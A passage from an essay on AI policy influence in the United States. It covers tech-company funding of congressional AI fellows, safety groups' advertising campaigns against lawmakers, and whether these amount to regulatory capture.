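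Later that year Politico found that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other companies were helping to fund AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association also said the companies did not direct the fellows' work. In both cases, the funder may have gained influence without giving instructions, by paying for people who already shared its interests.

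If Congress ended these fellowships, many offices would lose the only person who understands the technology. Congress would do better to pay for more experts from public funds. Until then, offices should publish who pays each fellow and keep fellows from working on bills that directly affect their funders' investments.

Safety groups also advertise to pressure lawmakers. Before the midterms they were running new advertisements almost daily, according to Hashim and colleagues, while industry groups accused them of exaggerating voters' interest in AI and preparing to take credit for other people's victories. The charge of exaggeration had some merit, since fewer than 0.5% of respondents in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres as the most important issue to their vote, though people can want regulation without making it their top priority.

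Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Representative Trahan not to override state AI laws, and her November revision left the stronger ones in place. Many people would have called this capture if a company had won such a change, so the case is a useful check on whether critics apply the capture test evenly. However, House Democrats, state officials and other safety groups had all asked for the same thing, so the advertisements may have made no difference.
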